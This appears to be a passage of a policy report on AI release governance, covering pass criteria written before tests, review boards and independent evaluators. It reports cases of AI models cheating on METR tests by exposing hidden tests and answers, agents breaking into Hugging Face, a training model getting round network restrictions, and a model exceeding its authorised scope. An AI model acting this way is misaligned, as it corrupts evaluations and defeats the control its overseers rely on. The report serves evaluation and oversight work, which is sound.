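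On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier it had dropped its general pledge to do this. Together, these decisions fit Mowshowitz's earlier prediction that the leading companies would change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, but would act on an obvious danger even if the model had not technically crossed any threshold. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made good release decisions so far. He still wanted them to honour thresholds that seem wrong in the particular case, and to require much stronger grounds for changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it. Outsiders cannot see most of what a company knows about its models, so a threshold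 that the company follows only when it agrees with the result does not protect them when its judgement is wrong.

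## Writing the pass criterion before the test

An evaluator who fixes the pass criterion before seeing any results cannot adjust it to suit them. Scientists call this preregistration. They write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it, and file a dated copy where others can check it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with three models in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, but none of the companies stated concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions about the model's abilities wrong.

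### Who writes the criterion and what it must show

OpenAI drafts and approves its own criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind OpenAI's thresholds and scores the company 25% on outside validation of those models.

A sensible compromise is for company staff, who know the model best, to draft the pass criterion and for people with no stake in the release to approve it before anyone has test results. The approval matters because a criterion written before the test can still be lenient. For example, a company could register in advance that its model passes unless the model solves every task, and then follow that plan.

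The drafter also has to say whether the evidence must show the danger or rule it out, which the invented company's framework left open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example of good drafting. Its imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of the skill and would lead to further testing.

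### Three successes in 20 runs

Suppose a rule requires a success rate below 20% on a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 3 of 20 runs. The model passes if the rule applies to the observed rate, which is 15%. But with only 20 runs, the true rate could be much higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which 3 or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time. That bound is about 34%, so the model fails if it must be below 20%. With no successes, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, or about 14%, and the model passes either way.

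| Successes in 20 runs | Observed rate | Upper bound | Verdict on observed rate | Verdict on upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 5% | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 15% | 34% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | Fail | Fail |

A model with a true rate of 25% has a 23% chance of a false pass if the criterion uses the observed rate, and a chance below 1% if it uses the bound. But with only 20 runs, a single success is enough to fail a model under the bound, so a model with a true rate of 10%, well inside the limit, would pass only 12% of the time. With 100 runs, a model could succeed up to 13 times and still pass, and the model with a 10% rate would pass about 88% of the time. The drafter should set the number of runs together with the limit, and check that the evaluator will have time to complete them.

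Testing laboratories in other industries have the same difficulty when a reading is close to a limit. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body UKAS, covers the problem and accompanies ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that when a customer wants a statement that an item meets a specification, there must be a clearly defined decision rule for how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. One common rule, simple acceptance, ignores the uncertainty. Laboratories may use a lenient rule like this if they define it, but TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, warns that under simple acceptance the chance of wrongly accepting an item close to the limit can reach 50%.

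### Tasks and effort

Small differences in the tasks can change whether a model passes. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions with a single correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. If the pass criterion had been "no better than the previous model", o3 would have passed the first version and failed the harder one.

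The criterion should therefore specify the tasks, the answer format and the grounds for dropping a task. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for evaluation reports, includes a public, timestamped plan with criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. Such a plan could require evaluators who search for faulty tasks to check both the failed and the solved ones. This rule would have removed much of the suspicion about the evaluator who dropped ten leaked hacking tasks.

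The criterion also needs a number for how much effort goes into the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower-bound estimate. A lower bound can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot rule the ability out. If passing requires ruling it out, the drafter should base the budget on what a real attacker could use and say what happens if scores are still rising when the budget runs out.

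Evaluators also need separate tasks for improving their prompts and for the final score, or they may fit the prompts to quirks of the test. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With the invented company's 40 hacking tasks, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. Even a model that solved none of 12 would have an upper bound of 22%, so it could not pass under a 20% limit. A drafter with a strict limit will therefore need far more than 40 tasks.

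### Scoring cheating and failed runs

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures task length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

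| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety framework had set a limit of 20 hours, the model would have passed only with cheating counted as failure, and then only on the central estimate. METR had a scoring rule in place before the test, because its standard method counts cheating as failure, but it still called none of the three figures robust.

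METR was right to be cautious, because under its standard rule a model that cheats more looks less capable. Whether this matters depends on the danger being tested for. Finding hidden answers in a test environment is a skill relevant to a threshold for hacking, but less so to one for ordinary research. The criterion should specify how to score cheating for its threshold, and allow a verdict of "no valid result" when a reasonable change in scoring would reverse the outcome.

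METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That may well be correct, but METR's own test did not establish it, and OpenAI had the right to approve the text. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating.

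The pass criterion also needs a rule for runs in which the model refuses the task. Suppose a model passes the test only if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs, and in 20 runs it succeeds 3 times, fails 12 times and refuses 5 times. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the success rate is 3 in 20, or 15%, and the model passes. If the evaluator excludes refusals, the rate is 3 in 15, or 20%, and the model does not pass. An attacker may get around the refusals, so a test of what the model can do should repeat those runs with refusals switched off.

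*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety result. It therefore recalculated its main results under 18 combinations of analytic choices, and under 384 in a separate exploratory analysis. An evaluator could list the reasonable scoring methods before a test and pass the model only if it passes under all of them.

### When the result is unclear

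In the 20-run example, zero successes would rule out a rate of 20% or more, and eight or more would show that the rate exceeds 20%. One to seven successes would do neither, and a model with a true rate of 10% would land in that range about 88% of the time. The criterion therefore needs a rule for results in that range.

The drafter could treat an unclear result as a fail, require extra safeguards, or order a fixed number of further runs. The criterion must not allow repeating the test until the model passes. If the test is judged on the observed rate, a model with a true rate of 25% has a 23% chance of passing one batch of 20 runs, but a 53% chance of passing at least one of three such batches. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside replication as especially useful for results close to a decision threshold, but replication helps only if the first result still counts.

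The invented company could settle all of these choices in one paragraph:

> The company may release the model without extra safeguards only if the model solves at most 13 of 100 new hacking tasks. An outside evaluator chooses the tasks, and the company does not see them beforehand. The model gets five attempts at each task, with refusals switched off and the best prompts and tools that engineers can build in two weeks on other tasks. Reviewers read every successful attempt. If the model cheats in a way that would work on a real network, the task counts as solved. If the cheat would not work on a real network, the evaluator repairs the task and runs it again. The evaluator also repeats any run that crashes. If the model solves 14 or more tasks, or the evaluator cannot finish, the company adds the safeguards. The company may not retest the same model.

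An expert might choose different numbers, but an outsider with the results could check the verdict against this text without asking the company what it meant.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that he believed OpenAI would have an AI research intern by September 2026, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

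The definition contains no success rate and no limit on human help. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That could be called a success or a failure, depending on how much supervision one expects an intern to need. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks produced 45 successes, 25 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes, the success rate would be 64% without the uncertain ones and 45% with them.

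OpenAI may also have changed its description of the goal. A published summary of the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the goal in March as an "autonomous" research intern, whereas the September definition has the system working under human direction. "Autonomous" may have been the journalist's word. Only a dated definition from OpenAI could show whether the company had made the goal easier to meet.

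Much of the other evidence measures activity. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, used a different measure when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

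OpenAI acknowledged many of these limits and called its measurement efforts preliminary, and no release depended on the milestone. But similar evidence bears on the self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and there the convenient conclusion for the company is that the model has not yet reached the threshold. If both definitions are loose enough, a company can use the same evidence to announce a milestone and to deny that it has crossed a threshold.

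### Changing the criterion

A criterion also needs rules for how it can be changed. The drafter should require the company to publish each change, and the reasons for it, before it takes effect, so that outsiders can object while there is still time to stop it.

Any change that loosens the pass criterion should require approval from a separate body whose members gain nothing from a release. If there is disagreement about whether a change loosens the criterion, the body should treat it as if it does. Changes that tighten the criterion can go through faster, though a regulator should check that their main effect is not to keep out smaller developers.

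A loosened criterion should apply only from the next model. This rule would have kept Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard from applying to the model it released eight days later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that researchers can work this way. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They used the first of the six for the confirmatory test and the other five to check whether the result persisted.

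Unlike outside researchers, an AI company's staff can test the next model long before release, so "next" should mean a model for which nobody at the company has yet seen relevant results. Otherwise the company could change the criterion after an unwelcome early score and still claim to have announced the change in advance.

After a rule change, the evaluator should publish results under both the old and new rules for a transitional period. METR did something similar when it expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, reporting the change and re-evaluating models under the new setup. In the leaked hacking tasks example, the evaluator would have published both the 55% fail and the 43% pass, and the fail would have stood until the evaluator could test the model on replacement tasks. Waiting for those tasks could delay a safe model, so the separate body might sometimes allow an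 exception if it publishes its reasons.

### Criteria that go out of date or invite gaming

Researchers have had a similar argument about preregistering experiments on AI systems. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, in response to the objection that it has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Reanalysing published studies is also nearly free, yet registers for such reviews have wide support because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing what to include. The paper accepts, however, that rigid requirements could discourage unexpected discoveries.

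A safety evaluator can still run any extra tests it likes, as long as it reports them separately. An unplanned result could lead to an investigation or block a release, but it should never turn a fail into a pass. Under this rule, an evaluator that benefits from alarming findings could keep testing until it found one, so a second team should reproduce an unplanned finding before it blocks a release for long.

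A criterion can become outdated, so the drafter can give it an expiry date and state a score above which the test is too easy to be informative. If the company has no approved replacement when the criterion expires, it should treat new models as having crossed the threshold, which gives it good reason to write the replacement on time.

Gaming is a greater danger when developers know the tasks, because they can train a model to do badly on them or refuse them. Publishing the limit and the scoring rules while keeping the tasks secret reduces that danger. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks. Secret tasks are harder for outsiders to criticise,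 however. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent party see the material and confirm in the published report what it has seen.

A criterion written in advance will still miss dangers nobody thought of. Passing should therefore be required for release, but someone should also have the power to stop a release for other reasons.

### What current guidance requires

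None of the guidance on outside evaluations from OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the international network requires a pass mark to be set before the test; STREAM comes closest to requiring one.

| Guidance | What it asks for | Pass mark before the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | The claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how cheating affected the score | Not required |
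| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing binding; it describes its members' practices | Not required |
| International network | An advance definition of what the test measures, separate tuning and final tasks, labelled versions, and a measure of uncertainty | Not required; the glossary calls preregistration best practice |
| STREAM | The scores that would rule an ability in or out, and whether the developer set them before or after the test | Recommended |

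OpenAI also asks outsiders who evaluate its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. This sensibly guards against weak elicitation, but it gives the company some influence over the evaluator's method. The Frontier Model Forum does not say that developers must let outsiders choose their own methods.

The network's guidance covers tests that computers grade automatically. It does not cover how to interpret the results, where a pass mark would belong, and mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other documents. The guidance draws on a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and described adoption as voluntary.

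OpenAI and the network both want evaluators to record changes to a test. Neither they nor the Frontier Model Forum says who may approve a change to the pass criterion or when the change should take effect, so anyone who commissions an evaluation has to write those terms into the contract.

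## Setting up an internal review board

Even a well-written pass criterion works only if someone inside the company applies it and stops the launch when a model fails. Developers give this work to internal review boards, which have access to evidence that no outsider sees. But board members usually owe their seats, and sometimes much of their wealth, to the company whose models they judge.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

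OpenAI has two layers of review. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees those decisions. The committee had four members and the authority to halt releases when Fortune (2025) profiled its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

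OpenAI confirmed that authority in October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also promised in the agreements to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions "safety and security" covers, so outsiders could not tell whose decision was final if the committee and management disagreed about a training run. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's determinations *may* go to the Safety Advisory Group for review, which leaves a similar gap.

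Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under an earlier version, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the officer also decided how to interpret the policy. Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024, and as a co-founder he presumably has a large stake in the company.

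Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the business. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. This safeguard is useful because a company in a race can nearly always argue that its model adds little. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

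Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for models near a threshold go to internal councils for approval. These councils include an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council chaired by executives. Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Neither framework describes a board whose members management cannot replace.

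| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Company staff, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in earlier versions; board and Trust must also approve marginal-risk cases | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Safety teams | Internal councils | Not stated |
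| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Leadership team | Not stated |

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

Several times in 2026, OpenAI made decisions that delayed its work or gave up sales. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 20 September, a model in training got round its network restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Eight days after the incident, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

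There is little public evidence of what the review boards did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the summer pauses, the restart of the large run on 28 August and the decision to release GPT-6 Astra without mentioning the Safety Advisory Group or the committee. OpenAI restarted the run before publishing the new framework, so whoever approved the restart was judging safeguards against requirements that outsiders had not seen. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face breach, but this does not show that the committee ordered a pause.

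OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her statement. Customers would dislike those faults too, so the company might have made the same decision for commercial reasons and may have given up less than it seems.

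The committee may have demanded these decisions or asked for them informally, or management may have acted alone because it feared lawsuits, regulators or another breach. The press releases would look much the same in each case. Minutes showing that the committee had asked for a pause before management wanted one would be good evidence of independence.

The best public evidence that the committee affects releases is Kolter's earlier testimony, given in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said under oath that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that management had not pushed back. This shows that the committee did more than receive reports. But Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee worked, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Management may have accepted the requests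 because it respected the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that were easy to accept.

A lawsuit may reveal more. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names the foundation as well as the company and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has tested the claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major developer had found.

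### What Meta's Oversight Board protects

Meta has more experience with an independent board in content moderation. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, reviews its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees formally appoint the members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide a case. Meta therefore cannot stop a member's pay over a ruling it dislikes.

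Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's recommendations on wider policy, but it doesn't have to follow them. In 2023, for example, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta took it down. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused.

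Meta also controls the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily but could not reverse them.

An AI company that copied this design would have a board that could fail a particular model but could not stop the company from raising the threshold for the next one. The trust gives the board only limited financial protection, because the company has to refill it when the money runs low. Meta also gives up little when it loses a dispute over one post. A board that could block a model worth billions of dollars would face much more pressure, so Meta's acceptance of binding rulings on posts is weak evidence of how an AI company would behave.

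### Choosing the board's powers and protections

Nobody has compared AI companies' decisions under different board designs. There are too few large developers for a good comparison, and they do not publish their boards' votes. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the Gujarat experiment and the undercover test of research ethics boards, is indirect. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found in 2002 that large American companies with more independent directors did not perform better, though they studied profits and share prices, not safety. The case for each feature below therefore rests mostly on how people are likely to respond to it and on what it would cost.

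An advisory board leaves the decision with the chief executive, who is accountable for it and may know things that safety specialists do not, such as how urgently customers need a model to repair security flaws. But management can ignore advice with few consequences. A veto is harder to ignore, though a mistaken one could keep a useful model from the public indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let the board's objection stop a launch unless non-executive directors overrule it in writing. The delays that Kolter described suggest an even simpler rule, that no launch can go ahead until the board finishes its review. The board would then need a deadline, perhaps ten working days after it receives the full evidence, so it could not block a model by never finishing.

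Members also have to be able to keep their seats after using their powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned in less than a week, after staff and investors protested, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The company's first Safety and Security Committee, formed the following May, included Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He left the committee that September. It is safer for non-executive directors to appoint members for fixed terms and remove them only for misconduct or neglect, with stated reasons. Fixed terms can leave a company with a weak member, which is an argument for limiting terms to two or three years.

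Members who own shares have a direct interest in the verdict. If a member owns $2 million of stock and a launch is likely to raise its price by 5%, a pass is worth $100,000 to that member. Shareholders would also lose from a disaster, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the gain comes at launch and the disaster may never happen. Many of the best-qualified people work at the company and own shares, so the board could hear their evidence without giving them a vote. Voting members would get a flat fee. Business ties matter as well. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. At that time, every director of the foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company.

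A board without its own staff sees mainly what management shows it. The coalition found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Alex Goryachev, a commentator, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and spread the team's work across other groups. If so, management could reorganise the people on whom the committee relied for evidence. Even if the board had its own staff, the company's engineers would still run most of the tests, and a second full test team would be expensive. But the board could check the most doubtful results if it had two or three technical specialists who answer to the chair and a budget for outside evaluators.

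The board also needs to hear bad news directly. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that members of the board that dismissed Altman "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that at the same trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

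The Hugging Face breach raises the same problem for internal tests. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack came two weeks later, and nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the warning. A company could require its test team to send results to the board and management at the same time, and to report any escape from a test environment within a day. It would have to define narrowly what must be reported, because a part-time board that received every alert would soon miss the important ones.

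Written reasons make it harder for a board to reinterpret a criterion without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents before a certain type of frontier training run continues, which would give a board a specific argument to accept or reject. But written reasons can be used in court, so lawyers may make them bland. Keeping the full version confidential and publishing a short one would reduce that problem.

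If the directors overrule the review board, the company should publish that they did so, and the main reason, within a fixed time. Board members who know this have less need to soften their advice, though some might use the threat of publicity to win a weak argument. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its committee used its powers. A company could do this without revealing technical details.

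The board, like any other evaluator, should be able to propose changes to its criteria but not make them alone. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to meet legal requirements, company officers and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days of the change. A stronger rule would require the committee's consent before looser criteria take effect, and outside approval as well if the committee proposed the change.

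### Two boards and a result on the line

Suppose the invented company is applying its rule that it must add safeguards if a model solves more than 13 of 100 hacking tasks. A week before launch, the model has clearly solved 13. On one more task it cheated, with a trick that would work on a real network only if the administrators had left a certain setting unchanged. The experts disagree about how often administrators do that, and so about whether the cheat counts as a solution. Adding the safeguards would take six weeks.

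Boards A and B each have five equally expert members. The chief executive appoints Board A, can remove its members at any time, and can overrule it without telling anyone. Non-executive directors appoint Board B for fixed terms and can remove a member only for misconduct or neglect. Only these directors can overrule Board B, and they must publish their reasons.

Each member, if left to judge freely, has a 60% chance of deciding that the extra task counts. If the members decide independently, there is about a 68% chance that at least three of the five will decide that it counts and Board B will require the safeguards.

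Board A's members know that the chief executive replaced a colleague who delayed the last launch. Nobody mentions this at the meeting, but when the members read in the company's summary that the trick is "unlikely to work in practice", they look a little harder for reasons to agree. If this lowers each member's chance of counting the task to 40%, the chance of a majority falls to 32%. If the chief executive then overrules half of the unwelcome verdicts, the company adds the safeguards only 16% of the time.

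Mixed designs show how the two rules work together.

| Can the chief executive remove members? | Can the chief executive overrule the board? | Chance that the company adds safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and members feel the pressure | Yes, and does so half the time | 16% |
| Yes, and replaces two members with certain supporters before the vote | No | 22% |
| No | Yes, and does so half the time | 34% |
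| No | No, and the directors do not intervene | 68% |

In the second row, all three remaining members must count the task, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. A binding vote does little if the chief executive can change who votes in the week before launch. Protected seats help more, but in the third row management can still ignore the board in private.

These percentages are invented, and real members who read the same file would not decide independently. Board B's verdict may also be wrong. If almost every network has the safer setting, the board has delayed a safe model by six weeks, and its members have lost nothing because they own no shares. Board A's company might add the safeguards anyway because its chief executive is cautious, and outsiders would then see the same delay from both companies.

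A company can check for this kind of pressure before it leads to a disaster. Before members discuss a result or hear what management wants, each could give a private verdict to a records officer who reports to the non-executive directors. If members repeatedly change their verdicts from "fail" to "pass" without new evidence, the directors would have reason to examine who had spoken to those members in the meantime.

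## Choosing and paying an outside evaluator

However well a company protects its internal review board, the members work inside the organisation they judge, so developers also bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic admits that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The table compares six ways to choose and pay outside evaluators.

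| Who selects and who pays | Conflict removed | Conflict left | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selects and pays a fee | Direct employment by the developer | A harsh verdict may cost the evaluator its next contract | Low, and quick to arrange |
| Developer selects; evaluator takes only credits or access | Dependence on fees | Dependence on access, which money may not replace | Somebody else must pay the staff |
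| Developer selects; donors pay | The developer's hold on the evaluator's income | Access again, and the donors' beliefs and investments | Constant fundraising |
| Developers pay a levy; a third party assigns | The developer's power to pick and drop evaluators | Industry pressure on the fund | A new body, and enough evaluators to assign |
| Insurer selects and pays, with its own capital at risk | The evaluator's direct dependence on the developer | The developer chooses the insurer | Data and capital that insurers may lack |
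| State selects and pays | Commercial dependence | Political pressure | Public money and scarce specialists |

### Fees, credits, levies and taxes

A developer that picks and pays its evaluator can start quickly and hire exactly the expertise it needs, but the evaluator has to consider whether its findings will lose it the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" A flat fee does not remove that worry, but a developer could reduce it by contracting for its next four models and agreeing to pay in full even if it ends the contract early. Failing the first model would then not immediately reduce the evaluator's income, though the evaluator would still want a renewal.

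Evaluators that refuse fees may still accept credits, which let them use a developer's models for free. Their work can require a lot of credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used one stolen METR key to spend about $600,000 in credits in three weeks, and that METR had trouble distinguishing the theft from its own heavy usage.

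An evaluator with enough money could buy its own credits for public models. It would still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy, and that is the larger of the two dependencies.

A pooled levy goes further by also taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The Gujarat experiment used a similar arrangement and also included re-checks. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* bases its model on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler safety, and argues for creating such institutions before the first disaster.

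Raising the money through a levy would probably be easier than finding enough qualified auditors or stopping the developers who pay it from influencing the budget. If a clearinghouse commissioned four audits a year for each of six developers, at $3 million per audit, the total would be $72 million, or about 0.07% of a combined revenue of $100 billion. Because the federation's fee would be opt-in, a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out. A compulsory fee set by a fixed formula would prevent that, and would also stop an unhappy developer from cutting its payments.

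An evaluator funded by taxes doesn't need the industry's money, but officials may want their own country's developers to succeed. The federation also thinks that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed American agencies to more partisan influence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

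### The evaluators' own rules on conflicts

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, followed in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. In it, the forum asks for five protections against conflicts of interest.

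- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or other reward should depend on the findings.
- The evaluator should disclose other potential conflicts and take steps to reduce them.
- The evaluator should be confident that its funding will survive an unflattering verdict.

These rules are sensible but have gaps. The signatories did not say how much business is "significant", or whether a minority shareholding counts as ownership. They also set no cooling-off period between working for a company and judging it. Another problem is that evaluators wrote both documents, so they drafted the pass criterion for their own independence.

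The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced links among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the forum's members, and argued that staff move freely between them. His test, taken from METR's own conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". People involved in the project replied by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, and he answered with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), on what he sees as its loopholes.

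AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company, and that the checklist answer was still "No". He is right that the question misses such cases. But AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant potential conflicts, and his evidence for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report. METR also estimated in the report that Anthropic was close to a threshold the company had not yet said it had met, so the report did little to favour Anthropic. A less candid evaluator could still complete the checklist without mentioning job talks, which is a good reason to ask about them directly.

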